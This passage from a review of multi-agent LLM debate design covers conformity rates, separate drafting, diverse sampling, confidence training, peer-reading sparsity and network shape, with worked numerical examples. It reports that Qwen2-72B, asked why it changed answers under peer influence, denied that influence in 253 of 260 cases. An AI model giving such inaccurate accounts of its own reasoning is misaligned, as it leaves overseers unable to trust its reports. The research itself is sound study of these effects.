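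The Doubt figures mean something different from the rest because the peers in that protocol end with the right option. An agent that was right alone but wrong in this protocol has therefore moved away from its peers. Weng and colleagues call this conformity too, but it is closer to distrust, and it was the largest effect in Llama 3.1-405B. All the rates also include some answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

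The results depended on how many peers acted together and how many earlier questions the group had discussed (the interaction time). When Weng and colleagues cut the number of peers acting together from six to three, Llama 3-70B's Doubt rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, with a sharp change as soon as one peer dissented. By contrast, a single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's Trust rate from about 30% to 39.9%. Increasing the interaction time from one question to five raised Llama 3-70B's Trust rate from 33.9% to 44.4%.

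They tried two prompts as remedies. The first replaced the usual "helpful assistant" instruction with a description of an independent thinker. It raised the independence rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly alone that it also answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt, from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3-70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2-72B. The second told the agent to double-check its answer, which lowered Llama 3-70B's Trust rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. A designer would have to test either prompt on the model being used.

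These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. BenchForm also tests a narrow situation, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, since agents in practice may answer before they see anyone else's view. The tested agent answers last and has no earlier answer of its own in the prompt, so the rates could be too high or too low for an agent that is revising a stored first answer.

### Having every agent draft first

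In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) modified an ordinary discussion by having agents draft their answers separately. In the default set-up, one agent drafts a solution and two others respond in turn. The researchers noticed that the later agents often polished the first draft instead of proposing their own solutions.

In their first alternative, All-Agents Drafting, each agent writes its own solution in round 1, and the agents then take turns in the discussion. Their second, Collective Improvement, starts the same way but replaces the discussion with rounds in which each agent sees only the solutions from the round before. This removes the speaking order, so it is close to the store-then-show procedure described above. It works only with voting rules, because no agent replies to a particular message and agrees with it.

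The tests used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Kaesberg and colleagues report gains over the default of 3.3% for All-Agents Drafting and 7.4% for Collective Improvement. Their summary table gives mean accuracies of 58.3% for the default, 62.8% for All-Agents Drafting and 65.7% for Collective Improvement. By these figures, the gain for All-Agents Drafting is 4.5 points, not 3.3, and they do not explain the difference.

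They attribute the gains to more varied answers, measured by the similarity of the agents' final texts. The evidence is mixed. A prompt telling agents to be critical made the texts about as varied as Collective Improvement did (similarity of 0.843 against 0.845) but added only 1.1 points. A prompt that let agents share reasoning but not final answers made the texts more alike and lowered performance by 6.4 points. Varied wording is evidently not enough, and the order of events may matter more. The results come from one benchmark and one family of models, so they are a reason to try separate drafting but don't show how much it would help elsewhere. Both methods were also compared with another discussion, so the gains don't show that either would beat a vote on the drafts.

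### Why separate drafts can share a mistake

Separate drafting stops agents from copying one another, but copies of the same model still find the same questions hard.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, which averages 70%. Three copies answer separately, and the majority answer is taken. The majority is right 99.3% of the time on the easy half but only 42.5% on the hard half, where each copy is more likely to be wrong than right and voting makes a wrong result more likely still. Overall, the majority is right 70.9% of the time, hardly better than one copy. The three answers to any given question are independent, but across questions their errors have a correlation of 0.30, because a question that one copy gets wrong is more likely to be a hard one.

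The usual way to make copies of a model differ is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that raising it beyond 1.0 did not make the answers more varied. Five samples from Qwen2.5-7B contained an average of 1.18 distinct answers at temperature 0.8, 1.45 at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. At 1.2 the model varied its reasoning, and sometimes wrote in Chinese or Korean, but it usually reached the same answer.

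### Ways to make first answers differ

Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli's nine models never read one another's answers, yet they were worth only about 2.2 independent voters. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites Kim and colleagues' (2025) finding of correlated errors at rates above 60% even between models from different providers. Mixing can still help. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the mixed panels beat the strong model alone, 66.4% to 62.3%, even with the strong agent speaking last, though some of that gain may come from the strong agent's repeated attempts rather than from its weaker peers.

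**Diverse samples from one model.** Zhu and colleagues draw ten first answers from one model and keep five, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. Suppose eight of ten drafts in the fence example give 10 and two give 11, the right answer. Five drafts picked at random would miss 11 22% of the time, while the selected five would always include it. In their tests, the share of questions on which at least one of the five answers was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1-8B.

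A correct answer in the pool helps only if the agents recognise it. Zhu and colleagues prove that diverse selection raises the chance of success, but the proof assumes that success never becomes less likely as the number of distinct answers grows, which is largely the point in question. The martingale result still applies once the pool is fixed. In their data, the correlation between the diversity of first answers and the gain from debate was positive but tiny, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Across six benchmarks, debate after diverse selection beat a plain vote by an average of about 0.7 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Llama. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam and the broadest of the six, it scored more than 2 points below the plain vote with both models.

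The selection also makes the five answers unsuitable for voting. If seven of ten drafts give the correct answer, 11, and the other three give 10, 9 and 12, the correct answer leads each wrong one by seven votes to one. The selected five must include all three wrong answers, which cuts that lead to two votes to one. Anyone using this method should take the baseline vote over all ten drafts.

**Confidence.** Zhu and colleagues pair diverse selection with a second change that affects how agents use the answers. Each agent states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, a peer's answer now adds its confidence w, between 0 and 1, instead of a full count:

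new belief = (a + W₁) / (S + W)

After hearing from its peers, an agent's belief in the right answer is (a + W₁)/(S + W), where a is its count for the right answer, S is its total count, W is the sum of the peers' confidences, and W₁ is the part of that sum attached to the right answer. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and hears from two independent peers who are each right with probability 0.6. If right answers come with confidence 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.63. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to 0.57. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that expected belief rises as long as confidence is positively correlated with being right.

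Untrained models barely meet that condition. Qwen's stated confidence scored 0.58 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and Llama's scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to train the agents to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence their peers stated. The scores rose to 0.75 and 0.76. During training, some agents stopped engaging with their peers and wrote only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree".

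Debate with both diverse selection and trained confidence beat the vote on all six benchmarks with both models, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Agents trained to pick the best answer without the confidence reward did worse on average, so the reward itself seems to help. But the panel drew ten first answers and then debated for several rounds, while the vote pooled five answers. A vote using the same amount of computation might do as well. The method also requires being able to train the model.

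Li, Tao and colleagues gave three agents partly different sets of documents. Their 375 questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and each had up to 30 documents from before the outcome. All three agents received the half most relevant to the question, and the program divided the rest among them. The agents forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

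Their argument for this splits each agent's error into a part from the shared documents, with variance σ₁², and a part from the private ones, with variance σ₂². If ρ is the shared fraction and the private errors are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is

ρ²σ₁² / (ρ²σ₁² + (1 − ρ)²σ₂²)

With equal variances and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, which makes three agents equivalent to 1.5 independent voters. If the agents share all their evidence, the correlation is 1 and they are equivalent to a single voter. Both figures are idealised, because documents about the same event overlap and even agents with identical evidence don't always make identical errors.

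The researchers scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.178 and got 77.9% of outcomes right. An ordinary debate scored 0.202 and got 73.9% right. The score was 0.206 when the agents split the documents but exchanged nothing, and 0.211 when they exchanged forecasts without reasons, so sharing forecasts alone did not help them pass on private evidence.

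Li, Tao and colleagues conclude that removing the split eliminates most of the benefit of deliberation, but their comparison shows a loss of about half. With every document shared and nothing else changed, the score improved from 0.206 to only 0.193, rather than to 0.178. Much of the difference between 0.178 and 0.193 could also be luck, since the full system averaged 0.189 over three runs with the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

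These panels beat single agents that had all the documents, whereas in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's split-evidence test a single agent with all the facts did far better than the panel. The results probably differ because the shared facts in that test were misleading, while the agents in these panels shared the most relevant documents and held only supplementary ones privately. Splitting evidence on purpose looks safest when no agent needs the private evidence to avoid a serious mistake, and the split is worth testing against a single agent that reads everything.

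### Keeping the first answers

Storing the first answers lets researchers compare votes taken before and after the discussion and see which answers changed, neither of which is possible with the final answers alone. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions. Before the discussion, 210 of their 300 answers are right, and a vote over them is right on 76 questions. After it, 30 answers have changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so 222 are right. If the final vote is right on 75 questions, the discussion has made the agents more accurate on average but the panel's vote slightly less accurate.

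The same records provide the single-agent baseline without extra runs. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* calculated a baseline accuracy of 75.1% from 24,500 stored first answers. It also ran a reflection control from the same starting point and calculated its strict conformity rate only over answers that had stayed stable in that control.

Asking agents why they changed their answers is no substitute for collecting their first answers. Weng and colleagues asked Qwen2-72B about 260 answers that had changed under its peers' influence, and it denied the influence in 253 cases. Llama 3-70B acknowledged such influence in 160 of 254 cases.

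Panels that speak in turn don't produce these records, so Xu and colleagues had to collect solo answers in separate runs. A designer who needs turn-taking can still have every agent write and store an answer before the first speaker sends a message.

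## Choosing how many peers each agent reads

After storing the first answers, the program selects which ones to include in each agent's next prompt. Most designs include all of them, while a sparse network includes only some. The reduction in reading is easy to calculate, but the effect on accuracy is hard to determine, and experiments have found both small increases and small decreases.

### How reading cost grows

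When all n agents on a panel read one another, each round of revision involves n(n − 1) peer messages, compared with nk if each agent reads only k peers. A panel of eight therefore processes 8 × 7 = 56 messages a round when fully connected and 8 × 2 = 16 when each agent reads two peers. With sixteen agents, the numbers are 240 and 32. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that every extra agent also gives the others more to process.

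Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, measured this growth with copies of GPT-3.5 answering GSM8K's school maths problems. In a fully connected network, four agents used 6,200 tokens per question and were right 80.5% of the time. Twelve agents used 58,400 tokens, more than nine times as many, and were right 81.8% of the time, a gain of 1.3 percentage points.

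Having each agent read fewer peers reduces input tokens by a smaller percentage than it reduces messages, because every prompt also contains the question and the instructions. If each message has 300 tokens and the rest of the prompt has 600, an agent that reads seven peers processes 2,700 input tokens, and one that reads two processes 1,200. That is 71% fewer messages but only 56% fewer input tokens. A sparse network doesn't reduce output tokens, because each agent still writes one answer per round.

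### Six agents at four densities

Most later work on sparse networks cites an experiment by Li and colleagues. They compared four networks of six agents, in which each agent read five, four, three or two peers, for densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5. All four networks started from the same stored answers, so none had an advantage from better first answers.

The tests covered a MATH subset of linear equations in one variable, GSM8K, and MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. In two further tasks, the agents judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, for helpfulness in one task and harmlessness in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the reduction in input tokens when each agent read two peers instead of five.

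| Task and model | 5 peers | 4 peers | 3 peers | 2 peers | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset, GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
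| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

On the MATH subset, each peer removed from an agent's prompt saved about 14% of the original input tokens. The saving was smallest on MathVista because every agent has to process the image again in each round. Without the image tokens, the saving there would be 40.6%.

Accuracy follows no such pattern. On the MATH subset, it rises by 3.5 points, falls by 4.5 and rises by 3 as the network gets sparser. Three peers gave the lowest score in five of the seven rows, and nothing about a density of 3/5 explains why it should do worse than the densities on either side. More encouragingly, two peers matched or beat five in every row, averaging 66.5% against 65.6%.

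Each GPT experiment used only 100 questions, so the ring's 2-point lead on the MATH subset is a lead of two questions. Suppose there were 7 questions that only the ring got right and 5 that only the full network got right. Two equally good networks that differed on 12 questions would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, 77% of the time. Starting both networks from the same first answers removes one source of noise, but each comparison then covers only one set of first answers.

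Two later papers compared a ring with full connection while testing methods of their own. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used panels of five different small models. In its larger test, the ring beat full connection by 0.3 points on MATH, 0.7 on MMLU-Pro and 2.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lead was 7.9 points on LongBench, where the questions come with long documents. Sun and colleagues attribute results like this to agents losing track of information in long inputs. They report using 1,000 questions from each dataset, but that can't be right for GPQA, which they describe as having 448.

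Gou and Liu found the opposite with six GPT-3.5 agents and 300 questions per dataset. Their ring scored 1.9 points below full connection on GSM8K, 2.5 below on logic questions (LogiQA) and 1.5 below on StrategyQA. The number of links may not be the only cause of the lower scores. Cutting each agent's peers from five to two removes 60% of the messages, but the ring used 72% fewer tokens on GSM8K, so its runs must also have had shorter messages or fewer rounds.

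### Why fewer peers could help or hurt

Li and colleagues gave a single agent between two and five prepared solutions and varied how many of them were correct. They did this with three GSM8K questions, 100 times each. Showing more solutions made the agent more likely to answer correctly when most of them were right, as on an easy question, and much less likely to when most were wrong. These results suggest that discussion doesn't help only because agents see more perspectives, which is the usual explanation and implies that removing perspectives should do harm.

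A simple calculation shows how these effects can cancel. Suppose an agent answers a two-choice question by adopting the majority answer among the peers it reads. On easy questions, each peer is independently right 70% of the time, so the agent is right 78.4% of the time after reading three peers and 83.7% after reading five. On hard questions, each peer is right 30% of the time, and the agent is right 21.6% of the time with three peers and 16.3% with five. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the agent is right 50% of the time whether it reads three peers or five. The best number of peers would then depend on the mix of questions, and a test with three questions can't show what the usual mix is.

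Li and colleagues also found that sparse panels took more rounds to agree, which they interpret as more room for useful debate. Slower agreement helps keep an early majority from overriding the only agent with the right answer, but it delays the spread of corrections.

The choice of peers matters more when the agents differ in ability. In one experiment on the harmlessness task, Li and colleagues combined one GPT-3.5 agent with five weaker Mistral 7B agents in a star, a network where five agents each exchange messages only with a sixth agent in the centre. The panel averaged 67.0% with GPT-3.5 in the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge, while a vote without discussion scored 64.0%. GPT-3.5's answer reached every weaker agent in round 2 when it was in the centre, but when it was at the edge, its answer had to pass through the central agent and reached the other four in round 3.

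This supports giving a stronger model more readers, but the difference is only 1.2 points, and a central agent spreads its mistakes as widely as its correct answers. The panel also did no better than its strongest member could have done alone. On the same task, GPT-3.5 scored 66.0% with a single answer and 67.0% with a vote over its own samples.

### Fixed, fresh and learned peers

If each agent reads only two peers, the designer still has to decide which two. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing them. Each panel had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote first answers and then revised them up to round 14. In the ring, each agent reads the same two neighbours in every round. In the random version, the program draws two distinct peers for each agent in every round, and an agent may get the same peer again in a later round.

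Information spreads faster when agents read two randomly chosen peers each round than when they always read the same two neighbors in a ring. With eight agents, an agent's answer in round 3 can reflect the first answers of five agents in the ring, counting its own, and an average of 6.2 with random peers. By round 5, answers in the ring can also reflect all eight first answers, so the difference may not matter much in a 14-round debate.

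Wang and colleagues also tried a mixture, with one fixed neighbour and one fresh peer, and two more elaborate methods. One method chose the type of network each round from the panel's uncertainty:

U = H / (2 log n) + m / (2n)

n is the number of agents, m is the number that changed their answers in the last round, and H is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all agents agree and log n when all n answers differ. The program used the ring when U was below 1/3, the mixture when U was between 1/3 and 2/3, and random peers when it was higher. If eight agents are split four against four and two have just changed their answers, U = 1/6 + 1/8 = 0.29, so the program still uses the ring. On questions with few options, the program rarely uses random peers, even when the agents are evenly divided.

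The other method adapted AgentPrune, which uses practice questions to learn which links to keep. It gives each possible link a probability, adjusts the probabilities according to whether the panel answers correctly, and cuts the least probable links. Wang and colleagues kept the same prompts, vote, and number of peers per agent (two), so this run isolates the effect of learning the links.

The table gives macro accuracy, the plain average over five benchmarks: two sets of school science questions, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the hardest part of GPQA.

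| How each agent gets its two peers | Rounds | Macro accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 14 | 76.27% | 57.3 thousand |
| One fixed, one fresh | 14 | 77.07% | 57.5 thousand |
| Random | 14 | 76.87% | 57.4 thousand |
| Network chosen by uncertainty | 14 | 76.53% | 57.3 thousand |
| Learned links | 14 | 76.27% | 57.6 thousand |
| Random | 3 | 77.33% | 12.4 thousand |

The 14-round scores are all within a point of each other. Learned links came first on MMLU-Pro and uncertainty-based switching came first on GSM8K, but neither kept its lead across benchmarks. Stopping at round 3 cut token use by 78% and produced the highest average.

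These figures come from little data. The text reports five runs with different random seeds but doesn't state the number of questions, and most of the printed averages and standard deviations fit three runs of 50 questions. For example, scores of 90%, 90% and 92% average 90.67% with a standard deviation of 1.15, which match the values reported for the ring on ARC-Challenge, one of the science sets. Five runs of 50 questions can't average 90.67%. If there were three runs of 50, the 0.60-point gap between random peers and the ring is a difference of four or five answers out of 750.

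Wang and colleagues measured three-round debate in two ways, which gives another indication of the noise. They ran separate three-round debates and also cut some of the 14-round debates off at round 3, which should be equivalent. On GPQA, the separate debates scored 43.33% and the shortened ones scored 48.67%. This difference of 5.34 percentage points is several times the gap between the routing methods' averages.

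They repeated the main comparisons with three other models on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and GPQA. The averages below come from their results for each benchmark, and the round-3 results come from the shortened debates.

| Model | Ring, 14 rounds | Random, 14 rounds | Random, 3 rounds | Tokens per question, random, 14 and 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 62.9 and 13.5 thousand |
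| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 62.3 and 14.1 thousand |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 40.6 and 11.2 thousand |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 33.5 and 7.7 thousand |

GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest of the four models, and its results look much like GPT-4o-mini's. Random peers and the ring tied on ARC-Challenge at 84.67%, and random peers led by less than a percentage point on GSM8K and GPQA. Stopping at round 3 raised accuracy from 84.67% to 88.00% on ARC-Challenge, from 98.67% to 99.33% on GSM8K and from 54.67% to 58.67% on GPQA. Both sets of scores come from the same debates, so the later rounds made the panel's answers slightly worse. Luna also scored below GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, which is surprising for a newer model and may mean the set-up limited its answers.

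Stopping early did not always help. GPT-4.1 scored 91.33% on GSM8K at round 3 and 96.00% after 14 rounds. Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, paired comparisons did not show that the ring or uncertainty-based switching was more accurate than random peers, or that random peers were consistently more accurate than either.

The study is therefore better evidence about which two peers to read than about how many, since it has no fully connected panel. It also has no ring that stops at round 3, so we can't attribute the short version's benefit to random peers. Its tables don't include a vote over the eight first answers, or a vote over as many separate samples as could be generated with the same number of tokens as the short debate.

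### Methods that select useful links

Random draws ignore what the agents have written. Selective methods use it to try to find the peers that will help a particular agent, and their reported gains are larger than those from random routing.

CortexDebate, the method of Sun and colleagues, gives the link from peer i to reader j the weight

W = C × R × I / S

C estimates the peer's ability from its model's size and the amount of training data. R is the peer's average stated confidence so far, and I is how much its texts have differed from the reader's. S counts the exchanges the peer could have had but did not, so the weight falls for agents that have participated little. As printed, S is zero before the first exchange, so the program needs a starting value. Each reader keeps the incoming links whose weight is at least the average for its incoming links.

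Suppose a reader has four peers with equal C and S. Their confidences are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and their differences from the reader are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The products are 0.08, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.06, and the reader keeps the second and third peers because their products exceed the average of 0.12. The third peer is less confident than the first but differs more from the reader. On MATH, taking difference and participation into account raised the number of clashes between viewpoints from 3.71 to 8.44 per question, and correct revisions from 1.26 to 4.83.

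In the larger test, CortexDebate scored 56.3% on MATH, against 49.5% for the ring and 49.2% for ordinary full debate, and used fewer input tokens than either. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with random peers. The closest comparison is a sparse graph without the link weights, which averaged 62.7% over eight datasets, against 69.4% for the full method. It is unclear from their description which links that graph contained.

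Gou and Liu did include random peers. Their method, DySCo, scores each possible link with a weighted sum, which has these default weights:

score = 0.30T + 0.20c + 0.25D + 0.15H − 0.10L

T is the reader's trust in the peer, c is the peer's confidence, and D is 1 if the two disagree and 0 if they agree. H measures how well their roles fit together, and L is the penalty for reading the message. Before H and L are included, a peer with trust 0.5 and confidence 0.9 that agrees with the reader scores 0.33. One with trust 0.4 and confidence 0.6 that disagrees scores 0.49, so it ranks higher. Each agent reads the messages of the two peers with the highest scores.

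Averaged over the three datasets, DySCo scored 82.7%, full connection 80.8%, random peers 78.9% and the ring 78.8%. We can't credit all of DySCo's 3.8-point lead over random peers to better links, because its agents also send short critiques written for the particular reader, its final vote weights each answer by trust and confidence, and a verifier's ratings help set the trust values. A simpler version that selected peers by past trust alone scored 80.2%, only 1.2 points above random peers and slightly below full connection.

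*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) specifically targets conformity with a system called DEAR. A small neural network receives measures of how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, then turns each of the six one-way links among the three agents on or off. A second network adjusts how randomly each agent writes. Training rewards both networks when the panel's final answer is right and leaves the language models unchanged.

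With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four maths sets and used 10.9 thousand tokens per question. Ordinary debate scored 65.3% with 33.5 thousand tokens, and a vote over 16 samples scored 66.6% with 23.7 thousand. Beating a vote that used twice as many tokens is a stronger result than most debate methods achieve. These comparisons don't show how much the choice of peers contributed, and the ablation described in the main text replaced the selected links only with all links or none. It would be easy to add a test that chose randomly among the same six links. The main results also omit how often agents abandoned right answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about conformity.

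Wu and colleagues also reran CortexDebate, and its advantage disappeared. On the maths sets with Qwen3-8B, it scored 63.5%, below both ordinary debate and a plain three-agent vote (65.2%), and used 43.2 thousand tokens, compared with 4.5 thousand for the vote. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 56.5%, compared with 56.9% for debate and 55.5% for the vote. Each panel had three copies of one model, so the ability term was the same for every agent and each agent had only two peers to choose from. CortexDebate may need a larger and more varied panel, but there is little reason to use it with a small panel of identical models.

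Other methods choose links based on evidence from the discussion itself. *SVR-MAD* (2026) adds links step by step according to how earlier exchanges turned out. It reports using up to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing debate method, with equal or better accuracy.

### Starting with two random peers

Gou and Liu varied the number of peers each agent reads in DySCo. With one peer per agent, average accuracy was 81.4% and the system used 3.2 thousand tokens per question. A second peer raised accuracy to 82.7% and token use to 4.4 thousand. A third raised accuracy by only 0.3 points and token use by another 32%.

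Two peers per agent is a sensible starting point on panels of six or more. This saves many tokens because there are fewer messages, and every experiment that measured token use found large savings. On short questions, a ring has scored from about 2.5 points below full connection to 2 points above it, so it is uncertain whether a ring will raise or lower scores. Sparse reading is most promising for long documents, but the evidence is one large difference from one paper.

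Choosing the two peers at random adds no overhead and needs no training. Designers considering a selective method should compare it with random choice while keeping the messages, the number of rounds and the voting rule the same, because the larger reported gains come from systems that changed several of these at once. On a panel of four, reading two peers instead of three removes only a third of the messages, so even a successful selection method can save little.

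## Choosing the shape of the network

After deciding how many peers each agent reads, a designer still has to decide how to arrange the links. Two networks with the same number of links can spread an answer at very different speeds, and one biased agent can do far more damage in some shapes than in others.

### How quickly an answer can spread

A fully connected network is also called a complete network. Removing one link from a ring leaves a chain, whose two end agents have one neighbour each. In a star, the outer agents exchange messages only with a central agent, the hub.

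Suppose one of eight agents correctly answers that the fence needs 11 posts and the other seven answer 10. The right answer can cross one link per exchange, meaning one round of revision after the agents give their first answers.

| Shape | Links | Density | Exchanges before one agent's answer can reach all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 8 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Chain | 7 | 0.25 | 4 from the middle, 7 from either end |
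| Star | 7 | 0.25 | 1 from the hub, 2 from any other agent |

The chain and the star have the same density, and their agents read the same total number of messages. But in two exchanges, an answer from the end of the chain can reach only two other agents, while an answer from any agent in the star can reach everyone.

These are the fastest possible times. An agent sends its own revised answer and doesn't forward what it read, so a hub that reads the right answer, 11, but keeps its own answer, 10, stops the right one from spreading. In many chains, the agents answer in turn, each reading only the previous agent's answer. A single pass then reaches the last agent, but no later agent can correct an earlier one.

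### A model in which agents average

The classical theory of how opinions spread through a network comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, such as its belief that the answer is 11. At each exchange it replaces that opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion after t exchanges, and wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives that opinion. No weight is negative, each agent's weights add up to 1, and the weight between two unlinked agents is 0.

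If every agent gives itself and each neighbour equal weight, the complete network agrees after one exchange. With eight agents, the most persistent disagreement shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 4 exchanges in a star, 11 in a ring and 38 in a chain. This is why network scientists summarise a network by its algebraic connectivity, a number calculated from the links that predicts how fast averaging agents agree.

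The shape also determines how much each agent's starting opinion counts. In the complete network and the ring, each agent's starting opinion makes up one eighth of the final agreement. In the star, the hub's makes up 36% and each other agent's only 9%, even though no agent set out to favour the hub.

Averaging also keeps beliefs within their starting range, which is easy to test. An average can't be higher than its largest input, so if eight agents start with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6, none can ever reach 0.7. The best-known extension, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, adds a constant pull towards each agent's starting opinion. That pull can prevent full agreement, but every opinion still stays within the starting range.

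### Beliefs that leave the starting range

Language models that deliberate can move outside the range of their starting beliefs. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave three copies of a model a list of symptoms and asked for probabilities over 42 diseases. The agents formed a one-way ring, so each read one peer, and they revised their answers five times. In one run with Llama 3.1-70B, all three agents gave nearly the same starting probability to the correct diagnosis, COVID. That probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value.

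An agent's belief in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of Llama's 30 runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. With a threshold of only 0.02, beliefs left the range in about 75% of runs for all three models.

Pokharel and Dantu explain the rise with a hidden anchor, a belief towards which the model keeps pulling the agent whatever its peers write. For an agent with one neighbour, the update is

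new x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

where x is the agent's belief, y is its neighbour's and b is the anchor. If both agents start at 0.60, averaging leaves them there. With an anchor of 0.95 and β = 0.34, about the average strength that the researchers estimated for Llama, the belief rises to 0.72 after one exchange and 0.80 after two.

To test the explanation, they fitted the equation to some runs and used it to predict the changes in another. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in those changes, against about 5% for the averaging models. It did worse than averaging for gpt-oss-20b and about as well for Qwen, so the evidence for an anchor comes mainly from Llama. The tests also lack a reflection control, so Llama might have grown just as confident by rereading its own answer. Nor did higher confidence mean higher accuracy. Llama's panels ended with the right diagnosis on top in 43%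 of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

A larger experiment did include a control without peers. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested eight small open models on 45 claims, some true, some false and some unsettled. Each test gave a model a prior belief and one peer's belief, then measured its revised belief from the probabilities it assigned to the digits of its answer. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the revised beliefs fell outside the interval between the two beliefs in the prompt. Excluding cases that the model's drift without a peer could explain, the share was 4% to 38%. When the two beliefs were well apart, 5% to 24% of the updates moved away from the peer's belief, which can't happen if the model is taking a weighted average of the two.

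Yet Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits deliberation closely. Across six language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation in agents' beliefs over ten exchanges. When fitted to only the first seven exchanges, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

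Two differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Abedini and colleagues scored predictions of the agents' beliefs, which are easier to predict than the size of each change because they change little from one exchange to the next. Each of their panels also included an agent that insisted on a wrong answer, so the starting beliefs covered a wide range and the other agents had ample room to move within it. Averaging can describe a panel that is pulled towards a determined dissenter and still fail for three agents that start in near agreement and grow more certain together.

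### One hub or many equal agents

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compared network shapes by having panels of seven agents judge 448 claims. The fact-checking site Snopes had rated each claim true or false in the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ended. In the centralized panels, six agents reported to a hub, or four reported through two intermediaries to an agent at the top, and the hub or top agent decided after one update. In the distributed panels, each agent read between two and six peers, and the agents exchanged judgments until they agreed, up to ten times.

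The agents didn't have full control over their own revisions. Each gave a verdict and a confidence, and the program then combined these with the neighbours' verdicts:

s = αpy / (αp + (1 − α)P) + (1 − α)Q / (αp + (1 − α)P)

The agent's verdict y is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and p is the agent's confidence. P is the sum of its neighbours' confidences, and Q is the part of that sum from neighbours who answered "false". The self-weight α runs from 0, where only the neighbours count, to 1, where only the agent counts. The program records "false" if s is at least 0.5.

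Suppose an agent answers "false" with confidence 0.8 and two neighbours answer "true" with confidence 0.65 each. With α = 0.75, s = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.325) = 0.65, and the verdict stays "false". If six neighbours do so instead, s falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.975) = 0.38, and the verdict changes. The same α therefore gives an agent's own answer less weight in a denser network, because the formula adds the neighbours' confidences instead of averaging them.

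The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which was right on 70% of the claims when it answered alone.

| Self-weight α | Star, accuracy | Ring, accuracy | Complete, accuracy | Exchanges to agree, ring | Exchanges to agree, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 70% | 74% | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 73% | 77% | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 75% | 82% | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 82% | 79% | 85% | 5.1 | 3.4 |
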